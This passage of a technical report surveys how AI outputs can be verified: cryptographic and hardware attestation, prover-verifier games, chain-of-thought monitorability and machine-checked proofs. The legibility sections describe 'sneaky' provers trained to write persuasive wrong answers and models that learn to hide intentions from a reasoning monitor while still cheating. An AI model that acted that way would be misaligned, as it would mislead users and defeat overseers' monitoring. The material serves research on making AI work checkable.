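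The referee does very little work, but the customer pays for every computation twice, even when nobody cheats. The providers' results must also match bit for bit, or rounding differences would cause disputes between honest providers. *Verde* (2025), which applies refereed delegation to machine learning, prevents this with a library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations. Song reports that the library slows inference on a single GPU by 58 to 98%. If that means each run takes 1.58 to 1.98 times as long, two providers together use about 3.2 to 4 times as much compute as one ordinary run.

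That is still far less than a cryptographic proof, but the guarantee depends on the providers being independent. *Verde* warns that providers might collude, or rent machines in the same data centre and suffer the same fault. For a closed model, there may be only one company that can run it.

### Hiding the test from the provider

In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) show how a customer can check a reply without running the model. The check relies on methods that let a provider compute on a prompt it can't read. In *secure multi-party computation*, for example, the customer splits the prompt into shares that look random on their own, and several servers work on the shares together.

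The customer hides three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt. The model processes them alongside the real tokens, but a rule in the attention step keeps the two groups from affecting each other. A trusted party has already run the correct model on many three-token sequences and published the output scores. The customer compares the provider's scores for the hidden tokens with the published ones. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so it can't deliberately treat them differently.

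This test clearly separates honest providers from dishonest ones. Running the same model in different batch sizes changed the output by at most 11 on the researchers' scale. The smallest difference they found for an altered model was 471, after one step of further training. They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20.

The three tokens add only about 2% to the work on a 128-token prompt, but they don't show that the provider processed all the other tokens. A second version of the protocol therefore adds one of 100 noise patterns to the real tokens, and the customer uses a small trained model to recognize the pattern in the output. The model is right about 99% of the time. If it has to be right on all 128 tokens and its errors are independent, as the paper's formula assumes, an honest provider would pass only 28% of the time, so a practical version would have to tolerate some errors.

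The private computation itself takes the most time. One private run of Llama-2-7B on 128 tokens took 22 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for a zkLLM proof. For a 100-token reply, Pal and colleagues report 2,260 seconds for the private computation and 35,860 seconds for zkLLM. The zkLLM figure assumes a separate proof for each new token. A single proof of the finished text would cover about 230 tokens and would probably take less time than the private computation.

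The protocol also requires public weights, and if it uses multi-party computation, the servers must not all collude. It makes most sense for customers who would pay for private computation anyway and can add the check at little extra cost.

### How a chip vouches for its software

None of these methods lets an outsider check a closed model both cheaply and without giving an auditor the weights. Trusted hardware does, provided the customer trusts the chip maker. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs there. It shows the customer what it is running through a process called *attestation*:

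1. At launch, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key whose authenticity traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects. That software can in turn check a fingerprint of the weights as it loads them.
4. If everything matches, the customer sends its prompt over an encrypted connection.

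For a language model, the processor, the GPU and the links between them all need this protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a setup in which Intel's processor and Nvidia's GPUs each produce an attestation. The GPUs release the keys for their encrypted links only after the checks succeed.

The provider can serve its ordinary floating-point model at nearly full speed. An attestation describes the environment the model runs in rather than a single reply, so the provider doesn't have to generate a proof for each request.

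### The overhead of encryption

| Hardware and task | Source | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| H100, inference | Chrapek and Copik | 4–8% |
| H100, one request at a time | Cited by Song | 15.4% |
| H100, 64 requests at a time | Cited by Song | 2.9% |
| B200, inference with well-configured software | Asad and Grunseid | About 1–3% |
| B200, inference with unmodified software | Asad and Grunseid | 30–40% |
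| Eight B200s, training | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13% |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that the slowdown from trusted hardware shrinks as batches and inputs grow, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200 GPU. The slowdown comes from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the GPU, which still does arithmetic at full speed.

On the B200, sending the GPU one command takes about 16 microseconds with encryption and 3.5 without, and a program may send well over a hundred commands for each decoding step. In a test with 181 commands per step, encryption raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and launched them together, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Most of the 30 to 40% loss therefore comes from software that a provider can fix. The loss from traffic between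 GPUs is harder to avoid. A large mixture-of-experts model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in low figures, but Chrapek and Copik's results from ETH Zurich are only slightly higher. The B200 study doesn't measure the time needed for attestation or for starting the protected environment. Both should matter little if one launch serves many requests.

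These losses are tiny compared with the GPU time a proof takes. In Solberg's test of ordinary FP8 serving, a request took about 1.4 GPU-seconds. A 3% loss would add about 0.04 GPU-seconds, while a Sable proof of the same text takes about 71.

### What the customer has to trust

With trusted hardware, the customer relies on the chip maker to design the protection correctly, keep its signing keys safe and never sign a false fingerprint. If someone extracted a key, the provider could use it to vouch for software it wasn't running, and the customer couldn't tell. Mathematical proofs avoid this risk because they don't depend on such a key.

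The provider also has physical access to the machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on the May workshop, says current designs offer only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and suggests tamper-evident enclosures as an extra defence. It says attestation is insufficient on its own against a state that controls the data centre, and proposes adding outside measurements, such as power use. Attestation is more convincing against a remote attacker or a dishonest employee without access to the hardware.

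Model size is another obstacle. The workshop report says current systems don't suit the largest frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Eight B200s together have about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so such a model has to run across several machines. Asad and Grunseid expect encrypted traffic between machines to be harder to speed up, but they didn't measure it. Song adds that attestation for particular GPUs doesn't help a provider that uses other chips, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

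For models with public weights, Pal and colleagues suggest combining trusted hardware with their hidden test tokens. Someone who forged an attestation would still have to return the right scores for tokens they couldn't identify. This protects the customer only while the hardware keeps the prompt secret, so it would not help against an attack that also broke the encryption.

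## Prover-verifier games and the accuracy cost of checkable answers

Attestations, fingerprints and proofs of inference show a company which model replied, but they don't help Bob, the student who wants to know whether "42" is the right answer. He can check the model's working only if he can follow it well enough to notice a mistake. Researchers call this ease of checking *legibility*, and some have tried to train strong models to be more legible by making them write for a weaker checker. The honest model may become less accurate, use more tokens, or both as a result.

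### The prover-verifier game

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks together on yes-or-no questions. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. The networks therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no. Ideally, they settle on a kind of evidence that the prover can supply only when the correct answer is yes.

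In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares contained a plus sign of a certain colour. It could look at only part of the grid, so it depended on the prover for a location to check. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier then checked whether that patch actually contained the plus.

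A verifier can score well in training for bad reasons, such as detecting a quirk in the prover's deceptive messages. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also searched directly for messages that would make the verifier output "yes". Its "yes" outputs were correct 100% of the time against the further-trained prover and 99% of the time against the optimized messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0% in both tests.

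The game works only if the verifier commits to its strategy before the prover does or at the same time. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, its best strategy is to accept only good evidence, because the prover will then supply good evidence whenever it exists. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit anything the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If they commit at the same time, a good outcome is possible, but they can also get stuck in an outcome where the verifier ignores the prover.

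### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models and grade-school maths. Their work at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family. The prover is one model with two roles. In the helpful role it should solve the problem correctly, and in the sneaky role it should write a wrong solution that looks right. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores how convincing each solution is. Training proceeds in rounds:

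1. The verifier studies correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers and learns to give the correct ones higher scores. The researchers know the right answers, so they can label every solution.
2. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems, with a randomly chosen role each time. Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, teaches it to play its role and convince the verifier.
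3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round starts again from the original versions of both models.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. An early wrong solution rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a later one, two friends have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution's only mistake is dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three and gives each friend's share as $100 instead of $75.

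The verifier also generally became harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the verifier from each round, and later verifiers generally took more training to beat. This gives much weaker assurance than the soundness of a cryptographic proof, or of a fixed program that checks answers by known rules, because it covers only the attacks the researchers tried, from provers in the same model family.

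### What people could check in 45 seconds

The small verifier is meant to stand in for a person. To test whether it does, the researchers hired 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with a limit of 45 seconds each. They excluded four people whose results were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. People judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those from the starting model.

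People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the starting model. This is good evidence that writing for a small model can help people too, at least for easy maths. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten judges who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

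The helpful prover still got fewer answers right than the one trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other, so the helpful prover gave twice as many wrong answers.

### Where the lost accuracy goes

The reward may be part of the explanation. Training shifts the verifier's scores for a batch of solutions to the same problem so that they average zero. A solution with a below-average score gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution with an above-average score gets that score as its reward if it suits the prover's role, and minus that score if it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores −0.3 and a wrong one that scores 0.8. The correct solution gets −1 and the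 wrong one gets −0.8, so training penalizes the correct solution more.

Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because one that put correctness first produced a worse verifier. Under that rule, the two roles quickly developed different writing styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier could then tell the roles apart by style, without looking for errors.

The two roles also share one set of weights, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round. The researchers suggest that practising wrong solutions in the sneaky role may have caused this. If so, some of the accuracy loss comes from the training method, and a provider could avoid that part by using two separate models.

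The most general explanation for the loss of accuracy is that the prover uses the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. Messy notes may be better than a tidy proof for working out the answer, so training the prover to write steps that a small verifier accepts can make those steps less useful to the prover. Kirchner and colleagues therefore warned that they might have overestimated the loss, and suggested having a separate model rewrite the notes afterwards.

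### How much weaker should the verifier be?

The training worked when the verifier's pretraining compute (the compute used for initial training on general text) was between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's, and it failed when the ratio was lower or higher.

With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable. The correct answer to one problem was a father's age, 45. The prover wrote a long passage about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then answered 385 dollars. A verifier that can't follow the maths can't distinguish a proof from text that vaguely resembles one, so training gives the prover no incentive to write a real proof.

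When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A large verifier can probably also solve grade-school problems itself and so judge the final answer without relying on the explanation.

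Within the working range, a larger verifier was safer. After the first round, no attack beat a verifier with one hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Two kinds of attack could still beat a verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. The researchers tuned their settings for the verifier at one thousandth, so better settings might widen the range. The right compute gap between prover and verifier could also be quite different for harder problems, where a verifier needs more ability to follow a proof at all.

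### Solve first, translate afterwards

In February 2026, Kim and Lee tried the OpenAI team's suggestion of separate rewriting. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer, and then its weights stay fixed. A *translator* reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a version that a weaker model can check. A faithful translation keeps the solver's final answer, right or wrong. The game also has a sneaky translator, which gets the true answer as input and writes a convincing argument for a wrong one.

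Let x be the problem, t the faithful translation and t′ the sneaky one. The verifier gives a text z a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. Let c(z) be 1 if the text's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let f(t) be 1 if the translation keeps the solver's answer. Averaged over problems, the verifier and the translator try to maximize

R_V = −½ [ℓ(v(x, t), c(t)) + ℓ(v(x, t′), c(t′))]

R_T = ½ [r(v(x, t), f(t)) + r(v(x, t′), 1 − c(t′))]

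Here ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the verifier's score matches the truth. The reward r is always higher for a translation that does its job than for one that doesn't, and among those that do, it rises with the verifier's score. The helpful prover's reward in the older game depended on whether its answer was correct, but the faithful translator's reward depends on whether it kept the solver's answer. Training for legibility therefore can't make the solver worse.

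Kim and Lee prove a theorem about the equilibria of this game, the outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The verifier commits first, as in the good versions of the 2021 game. An outcome is an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts every faithful translation whose answer is correct.
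- The verifier rejects every text whose answer is wrong, whoever wrote it.

The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, or that the reasoning will be legible if it does. Its proof assumes that the verifier can judge answers perfectly. Such a verifier could ignore the reasoning and accept any text with the right final answer, so all three conditions would hold even if the translations were gibberish. The pressure to write readable proofs comes from using a verifier too weak to do this, which the theorem doesn't model.

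When the solver is wrong, the objective requires the faithful translator to keep the wrong answer and make it as convincing as it can, just as the sneaky translator does. Bob then relies entirely on the verifier to catch the mistake.

### Results on a small model

The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. They trained on 16,000 grade-school maths problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models. The test set had 1,024 problems.

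| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Re-run of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. But the translator's instructions include that answer and require the translator to end with it, so the 99.8% measures how reliably the translator copies a number. It doesn't show that the steps before the number are valid or that they match the solver's.

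In one published sample, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver correctly computes 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation computes 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round also computes 126, but gives that as its answer. The faithful translation is shorter than the solver's solution here but harder to check, because a reader has to know that an addition is missing to tell which answer is right.

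Kim and Lee didn't test their translations on people, so the claim that they are more legible rests on sample translations. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. Their verifier has about a fifth as many parameters as the translator, while the OpenAI team's successful verifiers used at most about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Parameters and compute are different measures, but the gap between Kim and Lee's models was probably much smaller than the one that worked for the OpenAI team. In a preliminary test, a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters brought little visible improvement.

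The 22.3% is also a doubtful baseline. In the re-run, the prover had to write its proof directly, without first working out the problem in rough notes. The translated system had up to 2,048 tokens for the solver's working and up to 2,048 more for the translation. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the missing notes could be another main cause of the low score. A fairer test would let a single prover write notes and then a proof, with the same total number of tokens.

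### Writing every answer twice

Even if translation removes the accuracy loss, the honest provider still has to generate more tokens. If the solver writes 1,000 tokens and the translator writes 600, the provider generates 60% more output than it would without translation. The translator also has to read the problem and the solution, although reading takes much less GPU time per token than writing. If both models write at the same speed and the customer waits for the translation, the reply takes at least 60% longer.

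The extra memory can be small. In the experiment, the solver and the translator used the same base model with different small sets of added weights, so a provider could keep one copy of it for both. Training the translator and several rounds of verifiers takes more compute, but the provider does this only once for all later replies.

The overhead is lower for models that think for a long time before answering. If the solver writes 10,000 tokens and the translation still takes 600, the extra output is 6%. This assumes that longer reasoning doesn't require a longer proof, which is plausible when much of the reasoning consists of failed attempts. A provider could also translate only on request. If one customer in ten asked for a checkable version, a 60% overhead would average 6%.

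Translation takes much less computation than the contract debate, in which the two models wrote 21 times as many tokens as the plain task required. But its guarantee is much weaker, because nobody has proved how often a trained verifier accepts a wrong answer.

### Readable reasoning in larger models

Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, a long text in which they work through a problem before answering. People or other models can read it to check the answer or to catch the model planning something harmful. How well this works is called the model's *monitorability*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of monitorability, legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed). A chain of thought can score well on both and still misrepresent how the model reached its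 answer.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether more accurate models write less useful reasoning. The study collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on maths, science and logic questions. Two small models tried to finish each problem from longer and longer openings of the reasoning. Reasoning counted as more useful to a weak reader if they succeeded more often. Small models also judged whether maths solutions were wrong. The last column rates these judgements with a standard score that is high only if the checker catches most wrong solutions and raises few false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

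| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weak models (of 12) | Detecting its wrong maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th | 0.63 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.85 |

The most accurate model was almost the least helpful, but the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness across all 12 models was only −0.39. Magistral-Small was the least helpful, with an accuracy of 62%. Kimi-K2 was the most helpful and among the most accurate, so high accuracy doesn't rule out useful reasoning. The detection scores are also hard to compare because each model made different mistakes on problems of different difficulty. When the researchers planted similar errors in every model's solutions, the gap shrank, with detection scores of 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.93 for Kimi-K2.

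Length predicted helpfulness better than accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.68. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second, wrote 5,716 tokens on average, over eight times as many as Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh. These comparisons suggest that the main drawback of useful reasoning is extra tokens rather than lower accuracy, but they can't prove it because the models differ in many other ways. For the science questions, the link between helpfulness and error detection disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. A small model that doesn't know the relevant facts can't check them, however clearly the reasoning states them.

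### Buying back readability

An experiment on a single model measures this tradeoff more cleanly. Providers train models to reason more briefly because shorter reasoning is cheaper to generate. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B this way, then retrained it to make its reasoning more informative. The retraining rewards a chain of thought for making the model's own output easier to predict than other chains of thought for the same prompt do, and it focuses on the least informative ones. It also penalizes changes in which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, so that the model can't easily develop a private code.

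Another model graded the reasoning for legibility and coverage on a scale from 0 to 4. The results are for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The last score is calculated from the share of the loss that the retraining recovered.

| Version of GPT-OSS-120B | Sentences of reasoning, on average | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.8 | 3.79 |
| Trained to be brief | 24.1 | 3.48 |
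| Retrained | 34.8 | About 3.66 |

The retraining recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and made the reasoning 44% longer than the brief version, though still only half as long as the original. By the researchers' measure, the model kept 80% of its token savings. The tradeoff was worse on AIME, a competition maths test, where the model recovered 24% of the lost monitorability and kept 73% of the savings. Accuracy stayed the same or improved on AIME and on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, so the honest model's only disadvantage on those tests was using more tokens.

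Rewarding the brief model just for writing more worked about as well here, which suggests that the reasoning was mainly too short. Extra length helped much less when the model hadn't been compressed. Retraining the original version lengthened its reasoning from 70.8 sentences to 114.5, but the share of texts with at least one passage that clearly affected the final answer rose only from 42% to 45%, well within the margin of error.

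More readable reasoning can also be shorter. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Anwar and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model and its average reasoning fell from 482 tokens to 429. A monitoring model's accuracy at predicting whether the reply would be safe rose from 64% to 75%, averaged over safe and unsafe replies. Rewarding length didn't help in this case. The retrained model also gave fewer unsafe replies, so its behaviour changed along with its reasoning.

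### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* uses the term "monitorability tax" for the improvement from training that a provider may have to give up to keep a model's reasoning informative. If the provider rewards the model for reasoning that a monitor approves of, the model at first becomes more capable and better behaved, but with too much of this training it learns to hide its intentions and keeps cheating. Giving up some of the improvement doesn't make replies longer, and the loss is hard to estimate because the provider never trains the better model.

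Training for correctness made reasoning less readable in the OpenAI experiment with grade-school maths, but it doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability can rise as a by-product of rewarding correct answers. Letting the model use longer texts in training could reduce this gain even when it improved performance, and reasoning on harder tasks was consistently less monitorable.

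Measurements on the largest closed models are scarce because outsiders often can't see the raw reasoning. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI gives customers only summaries, and Google's API returns only a signed code that stands for the reasoning. Anthropic can return the raw text, a summary or just a signature. A provider that writes summaries already pays to generate a second text, although a summary may leave out steps that a checker needs. If a provider now writes a 200-token summary of a 1,000-token solution, replacing the summary with a 600-token checkable translation would increase total output by a third, compared with 60% if there were no summary to replace.

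## Self-Proving Models and machine-checked proofs

For some questions, a program with fixed rules can replace the trained verifier in a prover-verifier game. The honest model then has to write a proof in exactly the form the program expects, and it may fail to do so even when its answer is right.

### Soundness always, completeness on average

Amit and colleagues call a model *Self-Proving* if it answers a question and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. A person writes the verifier for one kind of question and proves in advance that it is sound, even against a prover that has read its code.

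The guarantee about the model is weaker, because a trained model only approximates the ideal honest prover, and a proof that is almost right can still fail. Amit and colleagues therefore measure a model's *verifiability*, the probability that the verifier V accepts:

ver(P) = Pr[V accepts y after questioning P]

Here the question x is drawn from some distribution, and y is model P's answer. A model is β-Self-Proving if this probability is at least β. If the verifier's soundness error is s, such a model must answer correctly at least β − s of the time. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can answer correctly without being able to prove its answer.

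An average can hide big differences between questions. Suppose β is 96%. The model might fail on 4% of its attempts at any question. A second attempt then almost always works, and the honest provider needs about 1.04 attempts per question. Or the model might fail every time on 4% of the questions. If Bob, the algebra student, asks one of those, retrying will never get him a proof.

### Proving that 6 is the greatest common divisor

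Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose Bob asks about 30 and 42. The model answers 6 and supplies the numbers 3 and −2 as its proof. The verifier makes two checks:

1. 6 divides both 30 and 42.
2. 3·30 − 2·42 = 90 − 84 = 6.

The first check shows that 6 is a common divisor, and the second shows that there is no larger one. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides 3·30 − 2·42, which is 6, so it can't be larger than 6.

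A wrong answer can't pass, so the soundness error is zero. If the model answers 12, it fails the first check, because 12 doesn't divide 30. If it answers 3, it passes the first check but can't pass the second, because adding or subtracting multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6.

The honest prover can find 3 and −2 with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly subtracts multiples of the smaller number from the larger:

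- 42 − 1·30 = 12
- 30 − 2·12 = 6
- 12 − 2·6 = 0

The last number before zero is the answer. Replacing the 12 in the second line with 42 − 30 gives 30 − 2·(42 − 30), which equals 3·30 − 2·42.

The verifier needs two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, however many steps the prover took. With numbers this small, this saves little work, and Bob could run Euclid's algorithm himself. The example is still useful because researchers can measure exactly how often a model gives the correct answer but fails to prove it.

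### Two ways to train the prover

In *transcript learning*, an ordinary program generates questions with correct answers and proofs that the verifier accepts, and the model learns to imitate them. This works well when the honest prover is fast, as in doubly efficient protocols such as GKR.

When proofs are hard to find, the trainer can sometimes create training examples by working backwards. Some cryptographic schemes need a prime number p together with the factors of p − 1, which are hard to find if p is large. The trainer can instead choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2·3·7 = 42, and 43 is prime. This makes the examples easier to produce, but the trained model still has to find the factors when a customer supplies the prime.

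The second method is *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*. The model writes its own answers and proofs, the trainer runs the verifier on them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This requires no honest prover, but the model must already succeed some of the time, because a rejection doesn't show where the proof went wrong. For this reason, Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcript learning. They report that a version of the second method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is now widely used to train full-scale language models.

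Longer proofs can require more training examples. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning needs at most on the order of C²/ε² examples, where C is the number of tokens in the proof exchange and ε is the permitted failure rate. Doubling C quadruples this bound. The theorem relies on simplifying assumptions that may not hold for real networks, so it is a rough guide at best.

### Right answers that the model couldn't prove

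The experiment used a small language model with about 6 million parameters, trained from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested on 1,000 new pairs. These are the results that Amit and colleagues published in 2024:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, intermediate steps and proofs | 98.6% | 96.7% |

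A later version of the paper gives 96.0% for the last figure. Learning to write proofs made the model about one percentage point less accurate, a small legibility tax.

Failed proofs of correct answers matter more. Without intermediate steps, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, and 97% of those were correct, so a rejection would give Bob almost no evidence that the answer was wrong. With the steps, the verifier rejected only 3.3% of answers, but more than half of those were correct.

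Reinforcement learning without intermediate steps raised a weaker model's verifiability from 40% to just under 80%. It took four million training iterations, which ran for a month and four days on one GPU. A training run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes on the same type of machine, so the slower method took more than 600 times as long. A provider pays for training only once, but for a large model it might be able to afford only the faster method.

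### What the intermediate steps add

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, like the three lines above. The model writes them after its answer and before the two numbers that make up the proof. A simple program then removes them so the verifier never reads them, but the provider still pays to generate them.

One of the paper's examples is 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1. In decimal, the answer takes 3 tokens (a sign, a digit and a marker), the proof takes 8, and three intermediate steps take 29. The model therefore writes 40 tokens instead of 3, mostly because of the steps. The experiments used base 210. In that base, the proof for this pair takes 6 tokens, and the intermediate steps take 27 tokens if there are three or about 63 if there are seven.

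The 13-fold increase is this large only because the answer is a single digit. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, another 37 would add less than 4%.

Amit and colleagues trained models with between three and seven steps of the algorithm, and more steps gave higher verifiability. Only 47% of the number pairs need three steps or fewer, but the model trained with three steps proved its answers more than 47% of the time, so it learned more than how to copy the algorithm.

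A provider could let the model call a program that runs Euclid's algorithm, and attach the result. Soundness doesn't depend on what writes the proof, so this would be just as convincing as generating the steps as tokens and would use far less compute. This works wherever a fast honest prover exists. Training the model to write proofs is more useful when there is no such program.

As Chen and colleagues point out, Self-Proving Models are for computations that already have interactive proofs. Someone has to design a verifier for each kind of question and prove that it is sound. Proof assistants such as Lean avoid much of this work by using one checker for any statement written in the proof assistant's language.

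### How Lean checks a proof

The FlashProve team used Lean to prove its protocol's guarantees, and mathematicians use Lean to check theorems. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order.

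Checking a proof is then like checking that a program declared to return a number doesn't return text. A small program, the *kernel*, works out the type of the finished object, compares it with the statement, and accepts the proof if the two match.

Authors rarely write these objects by hand. They write short commands, called tactics, that make Lean simplify an equation or split a problem into cases, and Lean builds the object from them. The kernel checks the finished object, so the tactics can contain bugs and an untrusted AI can choose them. The verifier still has to trust the kernel, and it should check which axioms the proof assumes, since an author can add new ones.

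Lean can also reuse results. Once a library contains a proof that Bob's two checks are enough for any pair of whole numbers, a proof about 30 and 42 only has to cite that result and supply 3 and −2. The kernel then does the arithmetic.

### How much longer is a formal proof?

The usual measure is the *de Bruijn factor*, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) traces the first such figures to a translation of a German textbook on the number systems, in which the factor reached 6.4 for the worst chapter. It gives 3 to 6 as a commonly reported range. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) calls 4 typical and says that 10 is not unusual. (Isabelle is another proof assistant.)

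Individual proofs vary far more than this. The union-closed proof has a factor slightly below 1, even though 53 of its 240 lines prove things the original paper left out. An existing library contained the background theory, and an automatic tool filled in many of the small steps. At the other extreme, *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) estimates factors of about 13, 21 and 25 for three sets of theorems, because the original papers skipped many intermediate arguments.

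The factor therefore depends on the informal proof as much as on the formal one. Skipping steps with the word "clearly" shortens the informal proof and so raises the factor. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) found that even the most obvious steps must be explicit in Lean, which makes simple proofs long and tedious. The extra detail has some value, since skipped steps can hide subtle mistakes.

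A missing library can add much more work. In *Formalizing the Solution to the Cap Set Problem* (2019), 900 lines of Lean replaced a page and a half of ordinary proof, and the project also added thousands of lines of general definitions and results to Lean's mathematical library. Later proofs can reuse those lines, so the first honest prover in a new field does much of the work its successors would otherwise have to do.

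*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports how much longer proofs became when AI agents wrote them in Lean. The agents worked from a blueprint, an informal but detailed plan of the mathematics. About 240 lines of blueprint became about 650 lines of Lean, a factor of 2.7. Short proofs grew more, one from ten lines to 70 and another from four to 40. Arguments in algebra usually grew by a small factor, while arguments that needed new supporting results could grow tenfold.

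### From length to cost

The factor of 2.7 compares the line counts of finished texts. It leaves out the compute a model uses for reasoning and for every draft that the kernel rejects, so we can't infer that the formal proof takes 2.7 times as much compute to produce.

As an invented example, suppose an informal proof takes 2,000 tokens and the de Bruijn factor is 4, so a formal draft takes 8,000. If the kernel accepts one draft in four and the model starts afresh each time, it writes 32,000 tokens of Lean on average. With the informal proof, the total is 34,000, or 17 times the informal proof alone. If the kernel accepts four drafts in five, the total falls to 12,000, or 6 times. The success rate can therefore matter more than the length of the proof. A model that repairs its drafts using Lean's error messages would probably do better than one that starts again.

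To measure the overhead of formal proofs, researchers would have to give one model the same problems to prove both formally and informally, and count all the tokens, including those from failed attempts. The price of formal proofs alone isn't enough, because it includes the cost of finding the argument, which an informal proof also requires. Dividing that price by the price of an informal proof of a different theorem would be meaningless.

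The divisor experiment and the test of frontier models by Shu and colleagues both show how often a model fails to prove an answer it got right, but neither reports how many extra tokens the model would have needed to prove those answers.

A provider can save some tokens by writing compact formal proofs, but *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* notes that these are generally harder for people to read. The kernel still accepts them, so readability matters only to customers who want to understand the argument as well as know it is valid.

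### A valid proof of the wrong statement

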